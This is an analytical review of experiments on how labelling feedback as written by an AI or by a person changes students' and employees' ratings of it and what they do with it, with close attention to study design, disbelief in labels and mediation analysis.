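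In studies where readers guess the source of a message, their guesses can depend on how much they like it. In *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026) on “Who Gives Feedback Matters”*, a blog post about the Lausanne experiment, Glessmer (2025) notes that before disclosure most students thought the teacher had written the better feedback. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier research by Escalante and colleagues and describe the relationship as circular, because readers use quality to guess the source and the source to judge quality.

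In Jacobsen's data, the gaps in ratings remained after the researchers controlled for message length and coded quality. This makes the circular explanation, that learners credited messages to a machine because they disliked them, somewhat less likely there but doesn't exclude it. The study's gaps of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations are best treated as an upper limit on the label's effect on those ratings. They are larger than any of the usefulness effects from random labels, as one would expect if the circular explanation accounts for part of the gap.

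Label swaps avoid both problems, but many of them ask students to judge comments on somebody else's work. This could make the label's effect smaller, because students can take criticism of a stranger's essay more calmly and have no reason to feel neglected when an AI reads it. It could also make the effect larger, because students who don't need the comments have less reason to look past the label and check whether they help. For usefulness, the two label swaps on people's own work gave d values of 0.46 and about 0.34, compared with 0.15 in Yu's study, which used a stranger's essay. These results fit a larger effect on one's own work, but three studies that also differ in country, task and type of software can't establish it.

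In experiments on people's own work, researchers also can't give everyone the same comments, because the drafts differ. They can keep the feedback process the same, but some people will still get better comments than others. Random assignment should even this out between the labels, but the variation adds noise, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

### When people don't believe the label

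Label-swap experiments depend on participants believing the label. In Morris and Maes's experiment, 50 people were told that a human assistant had written the comments they received. Of these, 23 (46 percent) did not believe it, 24 clearly did, and three were at the midpoint of the scale. One sceptic wrote that the feedback was "pretty clearly from an AI". Most of the people who were correctly told that an AI had written their comments believed it.

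Disbelief hides an effect. Suppose the human label raises ratings by 0.5 standard deviations among people who believe it and does nothing for the 46 percent who don't. The average difference between the groups is then

$$0.54 \times 0.5 = 0.27$$

and the experiment needs about 215 people per group instead of 64. If the sceptics resent being misled and mark the comments down, the average difference will be smaller still, and could even reverse.

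Morris and Maes excluded sceptics, who doubted the stated source of their feedback, from their main comparison, as they had planned in advance. After that exclusion, random assignment no longer protects the comparison from bias. People who received a clumsy comment may have been more likely both to doubt that a person wrote it and to find it unhelpful. Removing them would then raise the human group's average for reasons unrelated to the label. It is reassuring that believers and sceptics were similar in age, coding experience and attitudes to AI, but the comments they received may still have differed. The safest practice is to report the difference for all participants first, then for believers only.

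The rate of disbelief probably varies a lot between experiments. Yu interviewed the students in the teacher group afterwards and found that none doubted the label, although students may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they saw through a deception. Morris and Maes suspect that people on Prolific know AI writing unusually well. Their screening survey had also asked about AI a day or two before, which may have made some participants suspect AI. Students have much less reason for suspicion when their own lecturer returns an essay, unless the lecturer is known to use AI. When an experiment doesn't ask about belief, readers can't tell whether the label had a weak effect or participants didn't believe it.

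### What might explain the differences between studies

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing which feedback students preferred with how the AI label changed their ratings. Students preferred the human feedback in the Lausanne experiment and the AI feedback in Zhang's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their teaching assistants may not have had time to write good comments, which could explain the difference in preference. But ratings of the AI's comments fell after disclosure in both experiments, so the two studies agree on the direction of the label's effect.

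Second-hand reports of the same study also conflict. Three papers cite a six-week study of 48 learners of English by Escalante and colleagues as evidence of how students see AI feedback, but each reports a different result. Yu reports that the students generally preferred the teacher's feedback, Zhang and colleagues report that they preferred ChatGPT's, and Jacobsen and colleagues report that their preferences were evenly split.

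The identity of the human could explain some real differences between the studies' results, because an AI might compare less favorably with a respected teacher than with a fellow student. The human was the students' own course instructor in Lipnevich and Smith's study, an unnamed experienced teacher in Yu's, a teaching assistant in Morris and Maes's, and an educator in *Embracing LLM Feedback*, where 82 percent of participants said they had not been thinking of any particular person or AI system. The effects on perceived usefulness don't clearly rise with the human's standing, and Jacobsen's trainees rated LLM messages about equally whether they attributed them to an expert or a peer. None of these studies randomly varied the human's role alongside an AI label, so the evidence is indirect.

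Yu suggests that the bias may be stronger in China, where students traditionally treat teachers as authorities. Three-quarters of Yu's participants were descendants of overseas Chinese, although they came from 16 countries and almost half were from Indonesia. Their ratings don't support the suggestion, since the effect on accuracy (0.46) was about the same as among Lipnevich and Smith's American students (0.49) and the effect on usefulness was smaller. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which 87 percent of 114 Chinese university students preferred human feedback to ChatGPT's, but the feedback really did come from different sources, so differences in the comments themselves may explain the preference.

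The effect might also depend on the kind of comment. Morris and Maes gave each participant technical comments on the code and creative comments on the picture, and found no sign that the label affected helpfulness ratings of one kind more than the other (p = .22). Just as Yu's results aren't evidence of no bias, this isn't evidence that learners trust AI equally for the two, although Morris and Maes call it "robust evidence" against a difference. A difference between two modest effects is usually harder to detect than either effect alone, and the analysis again compared 49 people with 27.

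Experience with AI has shown no clear influence so far. Students' level, gender and field also had no clear influence in the Lausanne experiment, which has the largest sample in the table. Smaller studies have reported more striking differences. In Zhang's experiment, for instance, men rated the teaching assistants' comments as much less useful than other students did (2.67 against 3.46), but there were only 12 men. Such findings are worth retesting but are too uncertain to act on.

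The effect shows no sign of shrinking as people become more familiar with AI. Yu's effect on accuracy in 2026 was almost the same as the one Lipnevich and Smith found in 2008 with much cruder software, and Zhao's recent replication on emotional support, which used a newer model, found a slightly larger gap than the original. But no team has given the same comments and labels to comparable students in different years, and the comparison with 2008 is especially loose because the instructor's comments then were worded differently from the computer's.

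## Doubt about the machine or absence of a person

AI labels seem to lower ratings about as much now as they did when the software was far cruder. This is easier to explain if learners miss having a person than if they mainly react to how well the software works. But both explanations come in several versions, and nearly all of them predict lower ratings under the AI label in an ordinary label-swap experiment, so telling them apart requires tests where their predictions differ.

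| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Learners forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's | No gap until the author makes a visible mistake, then a wide one |
| Learners doubt that AI is competent | The gap closes when they see good evidence that the AI comments as accurately as a teacher |
| Learners doubt that AI can see what is particular to them | The gap closes when the AI knows their earlier work and their difficulties |
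| Learners treat AI as an outsider | Even a person who barely glanced at the essay gets better ratings than an AI |
| Learners miss a person's time and care | A person who barely glanced at the essay loses the advantage |
| Learners give people a bonus and AI no penalty | Comments with no label get the same ratings as comments with an AI label |

The bonus explanation is that learners rate comments higher when they believe a person wrote them, rather than lower when they believe an AI did. It doesn't cover why they do this, so it can be true alongside an explanation that does. For example, learners might favour a person's comments because the person belongs to their own group or because the person made an effort.

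### What the existing results count against

Intolerance of mistakes is the least likely cause of the drop. Dietvorst's forecasters turned against the model after seeing it perform, but students in a label swap usually read one set of comments from an author with no record of mistakes, and several of these experiments still find a drop. Students might be remembering other chatbots' mistakes, but in Zhang and colleagues' British experiment, those with long general experience of AI did not clearly judge the AI more harshly than the teaching assistants. When Vu's students encountered mistakes, they reacted similarly to both supposed tutors, though Vu and colleagues accept that errors over a whole term might make students less willing to rely on an AI tutor.

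The evidence against doubt about competence as the explanation is weaker. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, beliefs about AI's competence did not account for the gap in usefulness. Morris and Maes found no clear sign that the label mattered more for creative comments than for technical ones (p = .22), as it should have for people who think computers understand code better than pictures, but the comparison was too small to count for much. *GenAI or Teacher?* provides some evidence for the explanation, since students who knew more about AI rated its feedback more highly. However, skill in understanding and using feedback predicted their ratings better than knowledge of AI did, so some of them may just have been better at recognising a good comment.

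The idea that a machine can't detect what is particular to one learner has more support, though the numbers are small. A few of Vu's students found the human tutor more personalised. Seven of the 27 expected the human to work out what they needed from less information, and some of them explained themselves more fully to the AI for that reason. On the autonomy questions, one of the widest gaps between the tutors was for "I feel understood by the tutor." Glessmer reports that students in the Lausanne experiment typically associated "personalised" with teachers, but they did the same with "precise", "accurate" and "useful", so they may simply have thought better of teachers in every respect.

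The outsider explanation has weak support from Jacobsen's study, in which trainees rated LLM messages about equally whether they thought an expert or a fellow student had written them. Marót's findings fit it less well, because employees reacted better to an AI-written review if their supervisor had approved it.

Marót's result and the mediation analysis with 282 students both favour the missing-investment explanation. One result from Morris and Maes counts against it. People who believed that a human assistant was commenting on their code did not feel more strongly that someone was paying attention to their work than people who knew it was an AI, although the explanation assumes that the human label conveys this attention. The result weakens the explanation only a little because it comes from a single survey question and 27 people who believed the assistant was human.

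### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

Suppose students rate the same comments 7 under a teacher's name and 6 under an AI's. The AI label may have cost a point, the teacher's name may have added one, or each may have moved the rating by half a point. A third group that reads the comments without any label can separate these cases:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{human label} - \text{no label}) + (\text{no label} - \text{AI label})$$

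A group that sees no label makes it possible to separate a bonus for people from a penalty for AI. The bonus is the rating of feedback labelled as human minus the rating of the same feedback with no label. The penalty is the rating with no label minus the rating when the feedback is labelled as AI. Studies that switch the label on feedback seem to have left out the group that sees no label.

*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) reports an experiment on advertising. Ten professionals from a large consulting firm and GPT-4 wrote short texts for five products, such as an air fryer, and five campaigns, such as one for recycling. For some texts, a professional or GPT-4 wrote the final version after seeing the other's draft. Then 1,203 people rated the texts. Some participants were not told who wrote the texts. Others learned that professionals, AI or both had written them,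 but not who had written which. The rest saw the true author named beside each text.

Among people who did not know who wrote the texts, satisfaction averaged 5.29 out of 7 for GPT-4's texts and 4.93 for the professionals'. Telling people who wrote them raised satisfaction with the professionals' texts by 0.09 points (p = .003) and the price people would pay for them by about 20 percent. Satisfaction with GPT-4's texts fell by 0.05 points, which could easily be chance (p = .35). Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour humans and are not averse to AI.

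They also considered whether people were just impressed to hear that top professionals were involved. If so, people who heard this but weren't told who wrote each text should also have given higher ratings. But they were less satisfied with the professionals' texts than people who were told nothing (4.80 versus 4.93).

The experiment gives good reason to take a human bonus seriously, but it doesn't rule out a penalty. The p-value for GPT-4's texts implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a penalty of about 0.15 points to a bonus of about 0.05, so a penalty larger than the 0.09-point human bonus would fit the data. The fall from 4.93 to 4.80 is also larger than that bonus. Either this fall is chance variation between groups of about 100 people, or people marked texts down because they suspected an AI, which would be a kind of aversion.

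Results from an unlabelled group are hard to interpret because readers still make assumptions about who or what wrote the text. Students who get unlabelled comments from a course may assume that the teacher wrote them. A human label would then tell them nothing new, and the whole gap between ratings under the human and AI labels would look like a penalty for AI. If they assumed an AI had written the comments, the same gap would look like a bonus for people. Researchers should therefore ask the unlabelled group who or what they thought wrote the comments.

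Disclosure experiments include something close to an unlabelled condition, since every student rates the comments before learning who wrote them. Their results suggest a penalty for AI feedback as well as a bonus for human feedback. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, ratings of the teacher's feedback rose after disclosure and ratings of the AI's feedback fell. Ratings of AI feedback also fell in the experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues. In the British experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the only reliable change was a drop in how genuine students rated the AI's feedback.

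These students compared human and AI comments side by side, which may have encouraged them to move the two ratings apart, whereas Zhang and Gosline's participants rated texts from only one kind of author. The students also had their own guesses about who wrote the comments before they were told. Students who admired the AI's comments because a teacher seemed to have written them would lower their ratings on learning the truth. That would look like a penalty for AI, but they might only be removing the extra points they gave because they thought a teacher was the author.

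Asking people which of two labelled texts they prefer can't show whether they reward the human label, penalise the AI label, or do both. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues used this method in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* with rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Their raters could not tell human from AI texts without labels, but favoured those labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30 percent.

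### When a teacher or an AI gives the mark

The clearest evidence on how learners judge fairness comes from an experiment on marks. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, Fan and Qi, 2026) studied 250 seventh-grade pupils, aged about 13, at a school in Henan, China. The pupils imagined getting 6 out of 10 for a set of mathematics exercises, either from their regular mathematics teacher or from an AI system. Some also read that they got this mark because they had skipped steps and left out key derivations. All the pupils rated how fair the mark was, from 1 to 5, and how far they accepted it, from 1 to 7.

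| | Fairness, AI | Fairness, teacher | Acceptance, AI | Acceptance, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 2.86 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.95 |
| Reason given | 3.11 | 3.99 | 3.83 | 5.01 |

Pupils rated the teacher's mark as fairer than the AI's and accepted it more readily. Giving a reason for the mark raised the fairness rating by 0.82 points for the teacher and 0.25 for the AI, so the gap grew from 0.31 to 0.88. The acceptance gap also grew, from 0.85 to 1.18, though chance could explain that change.

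Giving a reason didn't improve pupils' views of the AI's marks more than the teacher's, which is evidence against the idea that pupils distrust an AI's marks because they can't see how it reached them. Zhang, Fan and Qi suggest that reasons made pupils more aware of the difference between a teacher who considers their situation and a system that applies rules. In *Embracing LLM Feedback*, by contrast, a short, general description of the LLM that wrote the feedback seemed to close the fairness gap. Learning how a system performs may reassure students in a way that a reason for one bad mark doesn't.

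The researchers also tested whether the marker affected acceptance through perceived fairness. They report that fairness accounts for 67.5 percent of the teacher's advantage in acceptance. That figure applies only to pupils who were given a reason, for whom fairness accounted for 0.79 of the 1.17-point advantage. Among pupils given no reason, it accounted for 0.27 of 0.84 points, about a third, and the confidence interval included zero.

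All of these results are uncertain because Zhang, Fan and Qi assigned whole classes to the four versions, one class to each. If one class happened to like its mathematics teacher, its ratings would rise for reasons unrelated to the experiment, and no analysis of individual pupils could detect this. Three of the classes had similar average fairness ratings, between 2.86 and 3.17, so the widening of the gap depends on the one class that got a reason from its teacher.

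Zhang, Fan and Qi also acknowledge as a limitation that they compared a teacher the pupils knew with an AI system they didn't. Trust built up over months could explain the gap, even if pupils have no general preference for humans. They propose comparing four markers (the regular teacher, an unfamiliar teacher, an AI alone and an AI supervised by a teacher) to separate the effect of knowing the marker from the effect of the marker being human. They also describe six experiments by Choi and Chao, with 2,794 participants, in which people found unfavourable decisions fairer when an AI made them, because an AI seemed more impartial. Lipnevich and Smith's weaker students likewise seemed to take a poor grade better from a computer.

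One reason for such disagreement may be that fairness means something different for marks than for comments. A mark is fair if the same work would earn it whichever student had done the work. Pupils can compare marks, and a marker without favourites has an advantage. A fair comment has to do justice to the particular essay, which a marker who says the same to everyone may fail to do. Students could therefore think an AI fairer than a teacher at marking but less fair at commenting. In the Henan experiment, the AI fell furthest behind when a reason was given, and the reason is the only part that resembles a comment. But it was one sentence about imaginary homework, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fair pupils would find a full set of AI comments.

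### Capability and personal treatment

Studies outside education also disagree about whether people show algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve this in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task needs no personal treatment. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

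MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives detecting fraud and sorting large datasets as tasks for which people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks for which they resist it. The studies covered 93 such contexts, and MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated each one for AI's capability and the need for personal treatment. In their supplement, Qin and colleagues divide the contexts at the median of each rating. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI:

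| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI rated as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

In the top row, where the coders thought AI capable, people still preferred a human if the task seemed to need personal treatment. Doubt about competence can't easily explain that, so this row matters most for the dispute over cause. Such doubt still matters, because in the bottom row people preferred humans even for impersonal tasks if AI seemed bad at them.

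Where feedback falls in this scheme depends on what it covers. Checking commas or reference formatting needs little personal treatment, and most students probably think AI is good at it, so they might even prefer an AI. Comments on the argument of a student's own essay belong in the right-hand column, where people preferred humans whatever they thought of AI's ability. The values there, −0.36 and −0.40, are close to the drops in usefulness found by Lipnevich and Smith and by Morris and Maes for feedback on people's own work. That may be a coincidence, because results vary widely within each group of contexts. The technical and creative comments that Morris and Maes compared were both about the participant's own program, so the scheme gives no clear reason to expect a difference between them.

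The meta-analysis provides limited evidence about students. Its coders rated the contexts, not the participants, and tasks that need personal treatment may differ from others in other ways, such as the stakes. The supplement lists no article later than 2022, so the studies largely predate today's chatbots, and no listed title refers to comments on students' work. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects on consumers and found a smaller average aversion (d = −0.21). They argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Qin and colleagues also found that AI did better in studies where each participant encountered only one of the two sources, which may help explain why Zhang and Gosline found no clear penalty.

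"Personal treatment" also combines two of the rival explanations. MIT Sloan describes it as a need for "human sensitivity or a personalized approach". A student may want comments that fit their particular essay, which an AI could supply with enough information, or may want somebody to care about the essay, which more information wouldn't provide. Under the scheme, doubt about competence is not a sufficient explanation, but the scheme doesn't distinguish between these two.

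### Why a measured cause is weak evidence

The best support for the missing investment explanation comes from a mediation analysis, as does the claim that fairness explains acceptance in Henan. In both experiments the researchers randomly assigned the label but only measured the proposed cause, which was investment in one and fairness in the other. Students may therefore believe that a comment's writer worked hard because they already like the comment. A good general impression could also raise both ratings.

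An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a human label improves students' general impression of a message by 1 point, and each point of impression adds 1 point to their ratings of the author's investment and half a point to their ratings of usefulness. Investment itself has no effect on usefulness. The label then raises investment ratings by 1 point (*a* = 1) and usefulness by 0.5. Suppose also that, among students with the same label, half of the variation in investment ratings comes from general impressions and half is random. Students who rate investment 1 point higher will then rate usefulness 0.25 points higher on average (*b* = 0.25), and

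$$a \times b = 1 \times 0.25 = 0.25$$

The analysis would attribute half of the gap in usefulness to investment, although investment caused none of it. If the investment questions captured students' general impressions perfectly, the analysis would attribute the entire gap to investment. A mediator can therefore look important just because its questions are closely related to the outcome. This also makes comparisons between mediators unreliable. Questions about the effort behind one message will probably correlate more strongly with opinions of that message than questions about AI's general competence will, whether perceived effort or perceived competence is the real cause.

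The Henan experiment has the same problem in a stronger form. Pupils rated whether the score was reasonable and, moments later, whether they accepted it. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was 0.72, and the two ratings may largely reflect one opinion. Zhang, Fan and Qi acknowledge that acceptance might influence perceived fairness as well as the reverse.

An experiment that varied the supposed causes directly would give stronger evidence. Every student could receive AI comments on their own draft, truthfully labelled as AI-written, while the researchers randomly varied what students learned about the system's competence and their teacher's investment. Half of the students would see a test in which the system's comments agreed closely with those of experienced examiners, and the other half would see a harder test in which they agreed less often. Half would also be told, truthfully,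 that their teacher had spent ten minutes reading their draft but had not seen the AI's comments. The teacher would read the other drafts later. Because the teacher could not have corrected the comments, knowing about the reading should not make students think the comments are more accurate.

The better test result should raise ratings if doubt about competence lowers them, and the teacher's reading should raise them if students miss a person's attention. Neither fact should help much if students simply see AI as an outsider. The researchers would also need to ask students how competent the system seemed and how much trouble anyone had taken, to check that each fact changed only the belief it was meant to change. About 350 students would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations from either fact, since every student counts in both comparisons. Testing whether evidence of competence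 matters less once a teacher has read the draft would take about 1,400 students, even if the teacher's reading reduced the effect of that evidence by as much as 0.3 standard deviations.

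## Whether lower ratings change what learners do

A student can act on a comment even with a low opinion of it. A student who is told that a sentence has no verb, for example, can add one without trusting or liking whoever wrote the comment. Lower ratings would do little harm if students revised just as well when feedback was labelled as AI-written, but more if they ignored good advice or worked less hard on the next essay.

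The studies so far show little sign of such harm. The believed source of the feedback made no clear overall difference to revision in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, the label swap with 282 American students or Jacobsen's study of trainee teachers. Two experiments from April 2026 found differences in behaviour, but in opposite directions.

### More changes under the AI label

After rating the comments on the smoking essay, Yu's 52 students took up to 45 minutes to revise it in Microsoft Word, with the program tracking every change. These are the average numbers of changes per student:

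| Type of change | AI label | Teacher label | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 11.00 | 7.62 | .017 |
| Addition | 8.88 | 7.12 | .296 |
| Deletion | 2.42 | 1.69 | .223 |
| Reordering | 0.69 | 0.79 | .887 |

Students who saw the AI label made about 23 changes each, and those who saw the teacher label made about 17. Only the difference in replacements was statistically significant (d = 0.70), and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of .0125 usually applied to four comparisons. The number of replacements also varied much more under the AI label (SD = 6.35, against 2.53), so a few students who made many replacements may account for much of the gap. The true difference is probably smaller than Yu found, as with any significant result from groups of 26.

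Yu concludes that students were biased against the AI's comments but used them more, and calls this a "dissociation" between opinion and behaviour. None of the differences in ratings was reliable, so the experiment supports only the claim that students used the comments more, and not very firmly. If students thought equally well of the comments under both labels, there is no conflict to explain. A more direct test would be to check whether the students who rated the comments lowest also made the most changes.

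Yu attributes the extra changes to students revising more freely when they don't feel that a teacher is judging them. A student who changes something the teacher didn't mention might expose a weakness, or seem to imply that the teacher missed a mistake. An AI poses neither risk, and Yu suggests that some students even enjoy showing that they can do better than it.

This is plausible, since a few of Vu's students felt more pressure with the tutor they believed was human. But Yu's experiment didn't test it. The essay was a stranger's, so its faults couldn't embarrass the students, and both groups handed their tracked changes to the same researcher. The questionnaire included a scale for the cost of the feedback to the student. Students who saw the AI label might have rated that cost lower if the label spared them some embarrassment, but they rated it slightly higher (2.51 against 2.41, a difference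 that chance could easily produce).

Distrust could also lead students to make more changes. Students who trust a teacher's comments may assume that the rest of the essay is fine, while students who doubt an AI's comments may look for other problems themselves. Researchers could separate this explanation from embarrassment by promising some students that nobody would see their revisions. The gap should close for those students if embarrassment causes it, and remain if distrust does.

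More changes don't necessarily mean a better essay, and Yu acknowledges that not judging the quality of the revisions is a limitation. A change could be as small as one Chinese character or as large as a sentence, so a student who replaced three characters would get a higher count than one who rewrote a confused sentence. The counts also don't measure how much of the feedback students used. The feedback contained only five suggestions for revision, and Yu reports that students whose feedback was labelled as AI-written went beyond what it asked for.

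### More time for those who believed in the assistant

Morris and Maes found the opposite tendency in a 25-person pilot for their coding experiment. Those who believed a teaching assistant called Cass was commenting on their code spent an average of 18.9 minutes on the colour module, compared with 7.0 minutes for those who knew an AI was commenting (d = 1.56). On the interaction module, the averages were 16.4 and 8.9 minutes (d = 0.88). The two groups rated the comments about equally helpful.

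However, the AI's comments arrived within five seconds, while Cass's took about two minutes. The longer wait might itself have made people slow down, or made the comments seem more considered. Morris and Maes therefore used three groups in their main experiment, which had 148 people. Two groups received comments labelled as AI, one after five seconds and the other after 60 seconds. The third received comments labelled as a teaching assistant's, also after 60 seconds. Comparing the two groups that waited 60 seconds shows the effect of the label without a difference in waiting time.

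The 27 people who believed in the assistant, or at least weren't sure, spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 seconds for those who waited equally long for comments labelled as AI (d = 0.61, p = .013). Morris and Maes had set a threshold of .01 because they planned to compare five kinds of behaviour, so this result narrowly misses it. The first group also kept the tutorial window in focus for longer (d = 0.56, p = .023), but they did not run their code reliably more often, write reliably longer or more complex programs, or rate the comments as reliably more helpful.

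Among people who knew an AI was commenting, those who waited 60 seconds wrote more complex programs than those who waited five (d = 0.55, p = .008), but did not spend reliably longer on the task. The difference in complexity does meet the stricter threshold. Morris and Maes suggest that the pause gave people time to reflect, although two participants thought the delay was a fault in the software.

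The 23 people who did not believe that a human assistant wrote their feedback did worst. They spent less time on the task than people who waited equally long for comments labelled as AI (d = 0.70, p = .007), and they wrote shorter (d = 0.82) and less complex (d = 0.77) programs. About a quarter of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10 percent in the other groups. Morris and Maes think these people may have felt misled and lost interest. If so, a human label that people don't believe would be worse than an honest AI label.

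### Why comparing believers is misleading

Comparing only the believers with the AI group loses the protection of random assignment, so a difference between people who tend to believe the human label and people who don't can look like an effect of the label. Suppose the label affects no one, and in every group half of the people are keen and spend 15 minutes on a module, while the other half are in a hurry and spend 10. If the keen people believe the label and the hurried ones don't, believers will average 15 minutes and sceptics 10. The AI group contains both kinds of people, so it will average 12.5. The human label will then wrongly appear to make believers work harder and sceptics work less. Morris and Maes found the same order, with believers first, the AI groups in the middle and sceptics last.

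Morris and Maes found that sceptics and believers were similar in characteristics such as age and coding experience, but these don't show how hard a person usually works on an online task for a fixed payment. Sceptics agreed less than believers that they would have made the same effort with nobody reviewing their code (an average of 3.04 against 4.11). Morris and Maes take this as a sign that doubting the label weakened sceptics' motivation, but people who need supervision to work hard would answer the same way. Participants didn't say whether they believed the label until the end of the session, so those who had enjoyed it and worked hard may have been more willing to believe that a person had been helping them.

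Morris and Maes don't report the result for everyone who received the human label, but weighting the gap for each subgroup by its size gives a rough idea of it. For time on task, the calculation is

$$\frac{27 \times 0.61 + 23 \times (-0.70)}{50} \approx 0.01$$

The table shows the same comparison for the other measures. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, from the group that waited 60 seconds for comments labelled as AI.

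| Measure | Believers (27) | Sceptics (23) | Rough average for all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 0.61 | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| Time with the tutorial in focus | 0.56 | −0.68 | −0.01 |
| Length of code | 0.33 | −0.82 | −0.20 |
| Complexity of code | 0.22 | −0.77 | −0.24 |

These averages are approximate because each original figure uses the spread of scores in its own pair of groups. With about 50 people under each label, the uncertainty is also around 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The averages give no sign that the human label made people work longer overall, and if anything the programs were slightly worse under it. The experiment can't show whether the label encouraged believers and discouraged sceptics by similar amounts or had no effect on either.

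On the project's web page, Morris and Maes write that people who receive AI feedback "invest significantly less effort in their work". That claim is too strong, because the result misses their own threshold and excludes nearly half of the people who saw the human label. The believers' extra time is also hard to interpret as use of the feedback. People received comments at the end of a module before starting the next, so the times mostly measure new work rather than revision. If the benefit for believers is real, it might show up in the average in a course where students know their teaching assistant and rarely doubt the label.

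### An experiment with call-centre employees

The clearest evidence that a label can change performance comes from a workplace experiment, *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021). The participants were 265 recently hired employees at a large financial company in Asia, whose job was to phone borrowers with overdue loans. For a month, each employee received a daily email that pointed out mistakes in the previous day's calls and recommended better wording. The company randomly varied whether an AI system or an experienced manager produced the feedback, and which of the two the email named as its source.

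Because the true source and the label varied separately, the effect of the feedback itself can be told apart from the effect of the label. The table shows how much the average employee collected per day, in local currency:

| | AI label | Manager label |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager produced the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees whose feedback came from the AI collected 12.9 percent more than those whose feedback came from managers. Employees who believed their feedback came from an AI collected 5.4 percent less than those who believed it came from a manager, and the loss was similar whether the feedback actually came from the AI or a manager. The benefit of the AI's feedback exceeded this loss, so when employees were told the true source, those with AI feedback still collected about 7 percent more than those with feedback from a manager.

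Tong and colleagues also counted the mistakes that appeared in an employee's feedback in the first week and had disappeared by the fourth, which is closer to measuring uptake than anything in the two 2026 experiments. Among employees who received AI feedback, an average of 18.4 mistakes disappeared with the manager label and 14.1 with the AI label. Among those who received feedback from managers, the averages were 6.3 and 5.3. The AI found about twice as many mistakes to begin with, so we can't conclude from these figures that people learned more readily from it, but the label made a difference among employees whose feedback came from the same source.

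In a survey after the experiment, employees whose feedback carried the AI label trusted its quality less and were more afraid that AI would replace them. Opinions and behaviour therefore moved in the same direction here. Tong and colleagues think both reactions reduced performance, though they did not vary either one directly, and the rise in fear was much clearer than the fall in trust. If fear of replacement caused most of the loss, an AI label should do less harm in a classroom, because students have little reason to worry that the system commenting on their essays will replace them.

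The experiment also predates feedback from LLMs. The company's system turned recorded calls into text, compared them with examples of good practice and recommended alternative scripts. None of the employees had received feedback from an AI before. The loss was clear only among employees who had been there about three months or less. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the stronger networks of longer-serving employees, but the subgroups were small, and every employee in the experiment was fairly new.

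### Effects over several essays

Most experiments with students end after one revision, so they can't show whether a label affects learning. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Feedback Source on Second Language Writing Performance* (Reynolds, Kao and Huang, 2021) followed 161 learners of English through four essays in an 18-week semester. All received a marked rubric and comments from an automated writing program. One group of 88 believed the comments came from their teacher, while the other 73 knew they were automated.

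The group that knew an AI wrote the feedback did better on the second and third essays but worse on the fourth. The study gives no good reason to think that an AI label steadily helps or harms learning. It was a quasi-experiment, meaning that researchers did not randomly assign individual students to the groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Chance or a different essay topic might also explain why the direction changed. Other possible explanations are that a novelty wore off or that a teacher's apparent interest matters more as a course goes on.

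In *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, Liu and Shi (2026) randomly assigned 287 undergraduates to three groups. Each wrote an argumentative essay on whether universities should require a course in AI. A week later, they received comments from an instructor, comments from Qwen (Alibaba's LLM), or only a general instruction to review their draft. Students knew whether the instructor or Qwen had written their comments. The two sets of comments differed in wording, but both followed the same criteria and were about 300 words long. Raters then scored the revised essays without knowing which feedback each student had received.

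Revised essays averaged 54.7 out of 100 with the AI's comments, 54.6 with the instructor's and 48.3 with neither, after adjusting for differences in the first drafts. Students rated the two sets of comments as about equally useful (4.82 and 4.80 out of 7). But they felt less connection with the AI, and they reported less interest in the writing task after its comments (4.90) than after the instructor's (5.16; d = 0.31).

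The AI label may have had a harmful effect despite the equal scores, because better wording from the AI could have made up for it, as it did in the call centre. The study also rules out only differences larger than about a third of a standard deviation. The revision was an odd test of learning, since revised essays scored about nine points lower on average than first drafts. Liu and Shi think students had too little time at the end of a long session and no grade to work for, so the comments only limited the decline.

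If the difference in motivation lasts, it could matter more than the equal scores. A student who enjoys writing slightly less might revise this essay just as well but put less effort into later ones. Liu and Shi studied only one round of feedback, so their experiment can't show whether that happens.

### How closely ratings and behaviour are linked

Liu and Shi's data also show that ratings are a poor predictor of what students will do. The correlation between a student's rating of usefulness and the score of the revised essay was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Usefulness ratings therefore account for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Even this overstates the link, because the students who received no real comments gave lower ratings and wrote weaker revisions. Usefulness ratings correlated even less with how deeply students said they had engaged with the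 feedback (0.16). This self-reported engagement correlated much more closely with the revised score (0.53).

The link between ratings and what learners do may be weak partly because a rating also reflects the rater's attitude to AI. In Morris and Maes's pilot, among people who saw comments labelled as AI, those who already trusted AI with creative tasks rated the comments much more highly (a correlation of 0.85), while attitudes to AI made no clear difference among those who saw the human label. Each correlation comes from only 11 to 14 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, someone who likes AI may rate its comments highly without intending to act on them.

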